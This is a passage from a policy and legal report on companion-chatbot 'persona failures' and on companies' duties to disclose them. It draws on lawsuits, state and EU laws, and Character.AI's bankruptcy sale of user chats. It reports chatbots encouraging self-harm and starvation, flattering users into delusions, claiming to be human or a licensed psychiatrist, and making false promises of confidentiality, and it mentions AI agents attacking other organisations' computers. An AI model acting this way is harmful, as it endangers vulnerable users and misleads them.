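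"Loss of control" is a more plausible route because it requires only one death or injury. A lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that disobeys its instructions and encourages suicide. But OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update within days, which suggests that it still controlled the model in the ordinary sense. To fit this category, a persona failure would probably have to involve resistance to shutdown or something similarly unusual.

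New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to alert regulators about safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The deadline applies only to incidents that qualify under the law, which is aimed at large-scale dangers. The duty to report falls on frontier developers, and a small companion company that rents its model would not usually be one.

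### The Federal Trade Commission can ask, but companies need not volunteer

Congress has not passed a law on companion chatbots. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House by August 2026, would require crisis information and break reminders for minors. The SAFE BOTs Act would impose similar duties but block states from regulating the same matters. None of the four main proposals would require companies to notify users after a persona failure, according to JCOTS's summaries.

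The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company said it had removed a harmful persona when it knew it had only added a filter, the FTC could challenge the statement. Leaving out a known danger could also be deceptive if it made the company's other claims misleading.

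The FTC does not run an incident-reporting system for chatbots, so a company that says nothing is harder to catch. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under this law alone. It can seek an order to stop the practice, and a company that breaks the order can then face fines.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to explain how they tested chatbots used as companions, limited harm to children, and told users and parents about the risks. These are the right questions to ask about a persona failure, but the answers go to the agency. JCOTS's account from August 2026 mentions no findings or penalties from the inquiry. The month before the FTC's orders, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards for children.

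### Why most companions fall outside Europe's incident rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Like New York's notice, this disclosure does not cover whether the chatbot is faulty.

The Act also defines serious incidents, which include AI system malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health. A suicide caused by a companion could meet the definition. But the duty to report such an incident to a national authority applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on the product's intended use.

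The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, credit decisions and policing, but not companionship. Emotion recognition is on the list, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as someone's voice or face. A companion that guesses a user's mood from typed messages would not be high-risk on that basis, while one that analyses their voice might be. A companion in a toy or medical device could also be high-risk if European product law requires an independent check.

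For high-risk systems, companies usually have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone died. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies are therefore unlikely to file such reports soon, even for the few companions in this category.

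Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This category includes models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, unless the provider successfully contests the classification. OpenAI or xAI might therefore have to report a death linked to its model. A company whose app runs on another provider's model would not usually have this duty, although it holds the conversations and is more likely to learn what happened. The model's provider may not find out unless that company tells it.

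The practical argument for the exclusion is that a broad duty could overwhelm regulators with reports of harms the software did not cause, since companions have hundreds of millions of conversations, many with people who are already unwell. But the rules now sort products mostly by purpose or computing power, which are poor measures of how attached users are. A reporting duty for widely used companions could start with confirmed patterns of encouraging self-harm, without covering every bad reply.

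### Italy reaches Replika through data law

Italy has done more than any other country to discipline Replika, using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law. In 2023, its data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italians' data, which led Luka to remove erotic role-play worldwide. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that the authority fined Luka €5 million on 19 May 2025.

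The authority found that Luka had not clearly told users what data it collected, why, or on what legal basis. It also criticised weak protection of sensitive information and the lack of age checks, although Luka said Replika was for adults. Besides the fine, it ordered Luka to give Italian users an updated privacy policy and an easy way to exercise their data rights. Luka also had to submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate content.

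The reporting function could help Luka find persona failures, and the 2023 order shows how quickly privacy law can change a product. But the fine came more than two years later, and the remedies Browning describes do not include telling minors or their parents that Replika may have sent the minors sexual messages. The law gave the authority more power over Luka's use of data than over the companion's behaviour.

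Under Europe's GDPR, a company must normally tell the data authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a data breach, and tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In October 2024, the companion platform Muah.ai disclosed that a hacker had stolen a database of users' chats, many of them sexual. If the GDPR applied to those users, the company probably had to notify them personally. The same duty would not apply if a companion wrote something dangerous but leaked no data.

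### The duties side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026, with later start dates marked.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Use of an AI companion | Every user | Start of the interaction, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Running a companion platform | Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
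| Adam's Law, notice | Known death or serious self-harm of a child based on the chats | A parent | As soon as practicable, from 1 July 2027 | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Adam's Law, audit | Completed child-safety audit | Attorney general, then the public | 30 business days, then 90 days | Same as above |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
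| New York RAISE Act | Qualifying safety incident | State regulators | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FTC Act | Deceptive or unfair practice | No duty to report | None | Orders, with fines mainly for breaking them |
| EU AI Act, chatbots | Direct interaction with AI | Every user, unless obvious | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
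| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority | Usually 15 days, or 10 after a death, once the rules apply | Set by national law |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, data breaches | Breach that puts people at risk | Data authority, and affected people if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority, without undue delay for people | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

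For the last three fines expressed as a share of turnover, the higher amount is generally the limit for a large company.

### Four days in December

Suppose a company whose companion app has users in California, New York and Europe releases a faulty update on 7 December 2026 and withdraws it four days later. The app has 500,000 chats a day. In 0.02% of them, or 400 chats over the four days, the companion encourages self-harm. The company rents its model from a larger developer and has annual revenue of $50 million. It identifies 380 affected users, six of them children in California, and knows of no injury.

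SB 243 applies to the California chats. It requires the company to have a protocol for preventing such replies but doesn't specify how well the protocol has to work. The company could argue that it maintained a protocol, which failed in only a tiny share of conversations. A user could reply that a protocol is of little use if it lets an obvious fault run for four days. A court might have to decide whether the company broke the law or followed it and the fault happened anyway.

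The company's first annual report, due after 1 July 2027, would cover 2026. It would give the number of crisis referrals, but not the 400 bad replies or the dates of the fault. New York's attorney general could investigate whether the company made reasonable efforts to detect and address users' distress, but the companion law would not require the company to tell her about the update.

Neither frontier-model law would likely require a report. RAISE would not yet apply, and the failure falls well outside SB 53 because it caused no deaths, injuries or loss of control. The FTC could act if the company falsely claimed that nobody had received dangerous advice, but the company would have no duty to contact the agency. In Europe, a text-based companion would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

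If one adult were hospitalised and the companion had contributed to serious harm, the larger developer might then have to tell the EU's AI Office, provided its model carried systemic risk and it learned of the case. The adult might also be able to sue under SB 243 if they lived in California and could show that a violation had injured them. These laws would still not require the company to tell the other 379 users what had happened.

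If the same fault occurred in December 2027, Adam's Law would add protection for the six California children. Prosecutors could ask whether the company had assessed the update and taken reasonable measures to prevent encouragement of self-harm. At one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $30,000 for negligent violations or $90,000 for intentional ones. If the company knew that one child had seriously self-harmed because of the chats, it would have to notify a parent where practicable and preserve the records. It would not have to contact the other five families unless there was a credible and imminent threat to their children, and even then it could contact the crisis line instead.

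So none of these laws would require the company to tell all 380 users that a faulty update had made the companion encourage self-harm. European users could have a right to a personal warning if someone stole the same chats, but not because the chats contained dangerous replies. Someone who was hurt might have grounds to sue but never learn that the companion's advice came from a fault the company had already found.

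## Who can be made to answer for the harm?

No law makes companies tell everyone who received a harmful reply, so most of these people have to work out for themselves whom to blame. They could blame themselves for continuing the conversation, the chatbot for what it wrote, or the company that built it. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that the company is morally responsible for harms it could broadly foresee, even though it can't fully control what its chatbot writes.

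One account treats talking to a companion as a kind of fiction. The philosopher Kendall Walton compared reading a novel to a children's game of make-believe, in which a cup can become a stethoscope. A chatbot's text works like the cup because it gives the user something to imagine with. One of the account's examples is a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she didn't believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. On this view, the chatbot can't be blamed, because a fictional character has no mind and so can't intend or neglect anything.

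Voinea and colleagues judge the people behind the fiction by a minimal standard. Anyone who makes something has a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm, as far as they can prevent it. People linked Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to suicides among young men after 1774, but he could not watch his readers or change the copies they owned. The developer of an online game can track players' behaviour in bulk and patch the game. An AI company controls less of the content than either of them, but it can analyse individual conversations and change the chatbot after release.

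Although users help write these conversations, Voinea and colleagues caution against shifting responsibility to them, because companies make the fiction hard to separate from real life. The companion appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers the user and imitates empathy, and the story never ends. They call this "leaky" fiction, though they think most users can probably still tell it from reality.

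The account is less convincing for users who aren't pretending. Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet Meta's "Big sis Billie" after the chatbot insisted it was real. Meta's responsibility in that case rests more on deception than on fiction. Voinea and colleagues also cite Luka's restriction of Replika as an example of a company noticing harassment and acting on it. Luka had the power to act but used it only after Italy's order.

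If responsibility depends on what a company can see, a company might try to avoid it by not monitoring chats. Voinea and colleagues respond that some risks are foreseeable without reading any chats. A company can predict that some users will become attached to a companion, even if it can't predict which ones. The researchers accept that other harms are unpredictable, and that monitoring software often misreads sarcasm and context.

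### When one person writes the character and another meets it

The argument mostly concerns people who shape their own companions, but on Character.AI the person who writes a character and the person who talks to it may be strangers. Suppose someone publishes a "strict coach" with instructions to be blunt and accept no excuses, and it praises a 15-year-old girl with an eating disorder for skipping meals.

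She influenced the conversation but did not choose the coach's instructions, so her part in creating the fiction is a poor reason to excuse anyone else. The writer chose the tone but, like a novelist, probably didn't know who would use the character. The writer can't normally read her chats, but can edit or delete the coach, and becomes more responsible once somebody reports what it is doing. A writer who deliberately told the coach to encourage starvation would be to blame from the start.

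The company's model turned "blunt" into praise for not eating, and the company decided to host the coach and let a teenager use it. On the first day, the company could foresee only that a coach might attract people who worry about their weight, but after a hundred similar conversations it could predict the next one fairly exactly. One party's blame also doesn't reduce another's. A malicious writer would deserve much of the blame, and the company would still have been wrong to ignore the hundred conversations.

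### What a claimant has to prove

Voinea and colleagues point out that moral blame does not necessarily bring legal liability. People who sue over chatbots in American courts mostly rely on four legal theories, which the coach example can illustrate.

In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. Courts in many states ask whether a practical, safer design was available, such as limiting diet and fitness characters to adults. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or should have known about a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, and did not adequately warn them. A disclaimer that everything a character says is made up may not tell a teenager that the coach could encourage an eating disorder.

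Negligence concerns the company's conduct. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947. Let $B$ be the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P L$$

Suppose checking coach characters would cost $200,000 a year, and without the checks there is a 5% chance each year of an injury causing $10 million in harm. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, which is more than the checks cost, so the company should pay for them. Courts rarely calculate like this, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of injury for a companion app. But complaints and failed internal tests can show that a company had reason to think the probability was high.

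A deceptive-practice claim is that the company misled consumers, for example by calling the app safe for teenagers. A state attorney general can often bring one without proving that the deception injured any particular person.

A family suing over a death has to prove that the product caused it, which is usually the hardest part of the case. Someone who talks to a companion for hours every day may have been ill or lonely beforehand. Chat records show what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened if the person had never used the app.

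### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. According to the lawsuit, Sewell had felt he was in love with a Character.AI character named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

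She alleged that the company had not alerted a parent or offered help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* reports that she also alleged that the chatbots had groomed and sexually abused him, and that the companies had knowingly released a dangerous, untested product. Google says it played no part in developing Character.AI's products.

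Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects "speech allegedly resulting in suicide". If the court had agreed, many claims about what a persona writes would have failed, even if the family could prove that the persona's words caused the harm.

American courts have long treated the ideas in a publication differently from a physical product. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against readers who became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, because product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. A company is therefore much safer legally if it can present its chatbot as more like a book than a car.

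Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. She was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, including missing age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas in the conversations. Conway did not decide whether Character.AI caused the death, because judges assume at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true.

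Her distinction is hard to apply to persona failures, because the fault appears only in words. A claimant would call excessive flattery a design choice, and the company would call it expression. Postmortems may help claimants argue that the fault was a design choice. OpenAI suspected a reward signal based on users' ratings and xAI blamed three lines of instructions, both of which employees chose.

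No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026 and agreed to settle with families in Colorado, Texas and New York, but did not publish the terms. A family can receive money sooner through a settlement and avoid a trial about their child, but a settlement isn't an admission of fault. These settlements also left other users without a verdict on whether the chatbots caused the deaths, and without a public account of what the companies had known.

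### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, after whom California named its child-safety law for AI companions, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT told their 16-year-old son "You don't owe anyone survival" and offered to help write a suicide note, according to eWEEK's *US State Officials Issue AI Giants Ultimatum over Teen Deaths*. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

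OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the chats contain, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and encourage suicide in the same conversation.

He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy, so OpenAI's admission about that update can't prove the parents' case. They would have to show a fault in an earlier version. Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic could help them more.

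Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, blaming ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. Public reporting shows no verdict in any of these cases, so the allegations about ChatGPT's part in the deaths remain unproven.

### Europe's new product liability rules

European Union Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, and its introductory text names AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless.

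The damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health. A breakdown that needs treatment could qualify, but ordinary grief over a changed companion probably would not. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability, but a court may reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. After a persona failure, the company may therefore have to hand over instructions, test results and complaints that an outsider could not otherwise obtain. But the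 directive does not require the company to volunteer this evidence, so the user must first suspect the product.

While a company controls the software, it also remains liable for dangerous updates and for failing to supply safety updates. The 1985 rules still apply to companions already on the market, but a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules. It is unclear whether a changed personality is substantial enough. According to the introductory text, information, such as the contents of e-books, is not a product. A company could argue that a character's messages are information too, which would revive much of the dispute in Garcia's case.

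### What Kentucky's lawsuit made public

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026, with many specific allegations blacked out. On 7 October he filed an unredacted version and shared it with Reuters, whose report appears in The Straits Times as *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. For nine months, parents reading the public complaint could see that the state accused the app of encouraging self-harm, but not all the supporting details.

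According to the unredacted complaint, one chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve themselves. Another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. Kentucky alleges that this happened in 2025 and that at least some of the users were children. In March 2025, a user e-mailed Character.AI's help centre, reporting that a chatbot had mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

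If the e-mail is genuine, a user gave the company a specific warning 19 months before the public could read about it. The e-mail does not show who at the company read it, what they did next, or whether the chatbot behaved that way with other people. It is also unclear whether investigators provoked some of the replies in the chats that Kentucky quotes, or omitted earlier messages that would explain them. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, although it has said that it prioritises users' safety. No court has yet decided whether Kentucky's allegations are true.

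Litigation can therefore force companies to reveal facts that no reporting law requires them to disclose, but it does so slowly and selectively. A complaint contains the examples that help the state, and a settlement may keep the rest from becoming public. Other states could still adapt Kentucky's legal theories to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

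### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, five days after Kentucky's new filing. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company blamed legal expenses as well as the high cost of computing power and staff, and said it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

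Bankruptcy immediately pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can generally keep enforcing their laws, but they can't simply collect the money they win. Google gets no automatic protection from Character.AI's bankruptcy, so it matters to claimants whether they can also hold Google liable.

On 2 December the company announced two winning bids. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new firm backed by the venture fund Octave, offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, as CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports. Other benefits bring the bid's total value to about $32 million. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims the company owns. As of 4 December, both deals still needed approval from the judge, who was due to hear arguments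 on 7 and 8 December.

The two bids come to $44.7 million in cash. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Lenders with security over the company's assets and the costs of the case usually come first. If $M$ is left for ordinary claims and those claims total $C$, with $M$ smaller than $C$, someone with a claim of $x$ receives

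$$x \cdot \frac{M}{C}$$

In a hypothetical case where $15 million is left to pay $75 million in claims, a family with a $1 million claim would receive $200,000, unless insurance or another defendant covered more. In October, CNA still described the settlements with five families as preliminary. If Character.AI had not paid its share by then, those families may have to wait with its other creditors to be paid.

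### Selling the platform with the conversations

The sale of the Character.AI platform includes its users' private chats. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale in November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale involved more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats are linked to profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave users it had flagged. Some users had described self-harm or suicidal thoughts to characters posing as therapists.

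The states complained that the proposed contract would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and would let the buyer resell the data. In a filing quoted in Athrappully's *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (2026), they argued that "bankruptcy does not suspend the law that governs this protected data."

Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, since the company had said it would wind the platform down if nobody bought it, and a shutdown would abruptly end many relationships. But the buyer could keep the app running under an enforceable promise not to resell the chats, so users'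 interest in continuity doesn't justify a sale without such a promise.

The company also said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That would meet one of the states' main demands. The exclusion may not protect a child who registered as an adult, unless Character.AI's age checks caught them. It is also unclear what would happen to chats that a user wrote at 16 if that user is now 18. Character.AI did not explain what it would do with the excluded accounts. Deleting them would protect children's privacy but could destroy evidence that their families need.

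Users had reason to expect more protection. Character.AI said on its website that it did not sell personal information for money, but its privacy policy allowed it to disclose data when selling the company. *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes a chatbot that made a broader promise, that anything users shared "stays just between you and me". Such a promise is a small persona failure, because the company had never guaranteed that confidentiality.

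The U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge approved one on 17 November but chose the company's narrower description of the job over the states' broader one, as Sullivan reports in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (2026). The ombudsman must tell the court what privacy users would lose or gain and how to limit the losses, but isn't tasked with finding out which users received harmful replies.

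### What notice do possible claimants get?

In an American bankruptcy, the company must directly notify people whose claims it knows about or could discover with reasonable effort. A published notice is usually enough for everyone else. The court normally sets a deadline for claims, and people who miss it may receive none of the money.

Character.AI told users in October that its service and subscriptions would continue, and reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts. On 5 November it posted a court-approved sale notice on its blog, in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The notice's title lists the proposed sale, the bidding procedures, the auction and the hearing. Someone who wanted to object to the sale could learn from it where to look, but it won't help a teenager recognise that a chatbot's advice to stop eating was part of a wider fault and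 might give them a claim.

The families who sued are known claimants. A harder case is a user who never complained but whose chats contain obvious encouragement of self-harm. Character.AI could argue that it need not search millions of accounts for possible injuries. The user could answer that the company had already flagged some accounts and given them risk scores. If those scores identify people who received dangerous replies, finding them might take little effort. The states also allege that Character.AI told bidders about its safety failures and legal exposure, but not the court, the states or users.

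Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that 55% of Character.AI's downloads come from developing economies, so most of its users probably live outside the United States. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, told a reporter that Indian law should require advance notice so that users can delete their data before it is transferred in a bankruptcy sale. Exporting the data first would preserve evidence they might need for a claim.

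### Who keeps the safety promises after a sale?

In a bankruptcy sale, a buyer usually takes over the assets free of most earlier claims. If Character Technologies sold its app this way, a family harmed in 2024 would have to seek money from what remained of the company, even while the new owner profited from the app. The new owner would have to obey current law and answer for any harm that it caused.

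A buyer can more easily drop a voluntary promise. Character.AI banned teenagers from open-ended chats in 2025 under its own policy. In its December statement, the company said that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. The judge could make that commitment enforceable by writing specific duties into the sale order, such as keeping the ban, preserving records of past failures and retesting the models before changing their filters. The states have asked for conditions that protect users. In October, they were also negotiating a settlement with Character.AI. The settlement could set safety terms if it also bound the buyer.

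Disney agreed to hire at least 60 Character.AI employees, most of the workforce, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. Under the contract that the states reviewed in November, the only employee the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. Most of the people who know why the app's filters exist therefore probably won't work for the buyer. Disney's licence covers parts of Character.AI's safety systems, but it isn't exclusive, so the buyer may receive them too.

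## What should affected users be told, and when?

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies asking them to tell users when a chatbot had exposed them to harmful flattery or delusion. No American chatbot law requires this. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, went to makers of general assistants, such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, and to companion companies, such as Character Technologies, Chai, Nomi and Luka, which is listed a second time as Replika.

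The attorneys general made 16 demands, including that companies notify exposed users "promptly, clearly, and directly". They also wanted a public log of incidents and repairs, figures on complaints about sycophancy, and published timelines for detecting and responding to dangerous outputs, such as 24 hours for the riskiest. They said a company that could not stop such outputs should recall the product, and in a footnote they cited the checklist that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives to sellers of faulty goods. They also called for independent audits of the models, which state and federal regulators could review, and for outside researchers to be free to publish their own tests without the company's approval.

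The demand for user notices is one of the vaguest. The attorneys general set no deadline beyond "promptly" and don't explain what a notice should contain or how much exposure would require one. They define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including any in which the chatbot sounds human. Read literally, this definition might require a company to notify every user whose companion claimed a human experience, such as having a nice day.

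### How the companies answered

The coalition asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 and for meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). OpenAI said publicly that it shared the concerns, was reviewing the letter and was still training ChatGPT to respond better to distress, but it did not mention notifying anyone. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not replied when *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) was published. Some companies may have answered more fully in private, but the coverage of the letter and the later lawsuits does not mention any company sending users such a notice.

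Joint letters of this kind have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* explains, so the companies could ignore this one. Its main effect was to record that they had been warned. The attorneys general of California and Texas had not signed it. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states that covered sycophancy, among other subjects. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report of the subpoena. On 14 October, eight states sued the company over allegedly misleading safety claims, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Five of the eight had signed the letter.

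OpenAI does notify some of those harmed by its systems. In November 2026, California sued the company over its experimental agents' attacks on other organisations' computers. OpenAI's spokesman replied that it had already "notified affected organizations", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The cases differ because a break-in has an obvious victim, while a chatbot's bad advice may have hurt nobody. Still, OpenAI can reach its own account holders more easily than the owner of a server its software has attacked.

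### Four models from other fields

Companies and hospitals already have to disclose other kinds of failure, and four of those duties offer something to copy.

| Model | Trigger | Who hears | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-breach notice | Unauthorised access to personal data | A regulator and often the people concerned | Lets people protect themselves |
| Product recall | A defect that could injure people | A regulator, buyers and the public | Gets the product out of use |
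| Adverse-event report | Suspected harm from a medicine | The manufacturer or a regulator | Reveals patterns across many patients |
| Clinician's disclosure | Care that went wrong and harmed a patient | The patient or family | Explains the harm and arranges further care |

The data breach notice is the easiest model to copy. A company works out which accounts an intruder reached and writes to their owners, who can then change a password or watch their bank statements. A chatbot company's logs should similarly show who used a faulty version and when. But unlike breach victims, who usually don't know that anything has happened, users of a faulty companion have already read everything it wrote to them. They just don't know that a fault produced it. The company has to get them to reconsider replies they may have found comforting or even treasured, which is much harder than getting them to change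 a password.

The attorneys general preferred recalls for products that a company can't make safe. A company can withdraw software overnight without the customer doing anything, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o, so the customer may never hear about it. Withdrawal also removes less of the danger than it would with a faulty toaster, because people may still be acting on what the chatbot told them. For example, someone who stopped taking a medicine because ChatGPT approved may still be off it after the rollback.

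Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect of a medicine without proving that the drug caused it. Persona failures need a similar system, since the cause of any one breakdown is so hard to establish. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) supports relying on people's reports with evidence from cloud services that run generative AI, where humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper adds that some harms come to light only if the people affected report them. However, reports about medicines go to the regulator, and other patients may hear nothing until it changes the label.

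The clinician's duty to disclose harm comes closest to what a badly affected user needs. In England, when care has gone wrong and seriously harmed a patient, the hospital must tell the patient in person, apologise and explain what it will do next. But the hospital knows who the patient is, roughly what the injury is and which member of staff is qualified to discuss it, while a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users often knows none of these things.

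A company could therefore adapt the breach notice for most affected users. The few who may be in danger would need something closer to the hospital's conversation. The company should also report the failure to a regulator, but that report can't replace either message.

### When is a public notice enough?

A public notice informs everyone about the fault, including people who have closed their accounts, users' relatives, journalists and other companies. It also puts pressure on the company to do better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. A personal notice tells a user that the fault may have affected them, so that they can act on it. A blog post works as a public notice but mostly fails as a personal one, because someone who trusts their companion has no reason to look for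 a postmortem.

The trigger for either has to be a pattern, not a single reply. Futurism's *Crunching Numbers* describes a study of chat logs from people who had fallen into delusional spirals. More than 70% of the chatbots' replies in those logs were sycophantic. Those were extreme cases, but if one flattering reply triggered a notice, companies would be writing to a large share of their users every week.

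A sensible rule would require a company to notify the public when it confirms a harmful pattern or when it changes the product to stop one, whichever happens first. Including product changes makes it harder for a company to delay notice by putting off confirmation, because it can't easily deny knowing about a problem it was already fixing.

A personal notice should depend on whether the information could change what the user does next. If a companion has encouraged people to stop a medicine, harm themselves, confront somebody, spend their savings or break with their family, many of them can still reverse the decision or get help. Sexual messages to a child also warrant a personal notice. For ChatGPT's goblins, users needed only a line in the release notes. Most people who saw Grok's antisemitic posts could tell something was wrong, so a public notice was enough for them, but the individuals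 it insulted by name deserved a message.

### Who counts as affected?

Companies should tell everyone who received the faulty behaviour, including people who came to no harm, because they usually can't tell who was harmed. They should also account for harm to people who never used the product. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that members of the public were harmed in 39% of the cases in the AI Incident Database, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some overlap between the groups. The database covers all kinds of AI, so the share of non-users is probably lower for companions.

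One such person sued OpenAI in April 2026. She alleges that GPT-4o fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write clinical-looking reports that described her as dangerous, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). OpenAI could not have sent her a routine notice without revealing his chats. A public statement that the model validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger would at least have given her something to show a client. If a company finds a serious threat against someone it can identify, it should contact the police or the person directly, without waiting for a notice to be approved.

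When a small company rents the model for its companion app, that company should write to the affected users, because it has their addresses and knows what its character is called. The law firm Fox Rothschild warns that companies using somebody else's chatbot may be liable for its output too. But the company can only notify users if the model's maker tells it about the fault, so its contract should require the maker to do so.

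### What the message should contain

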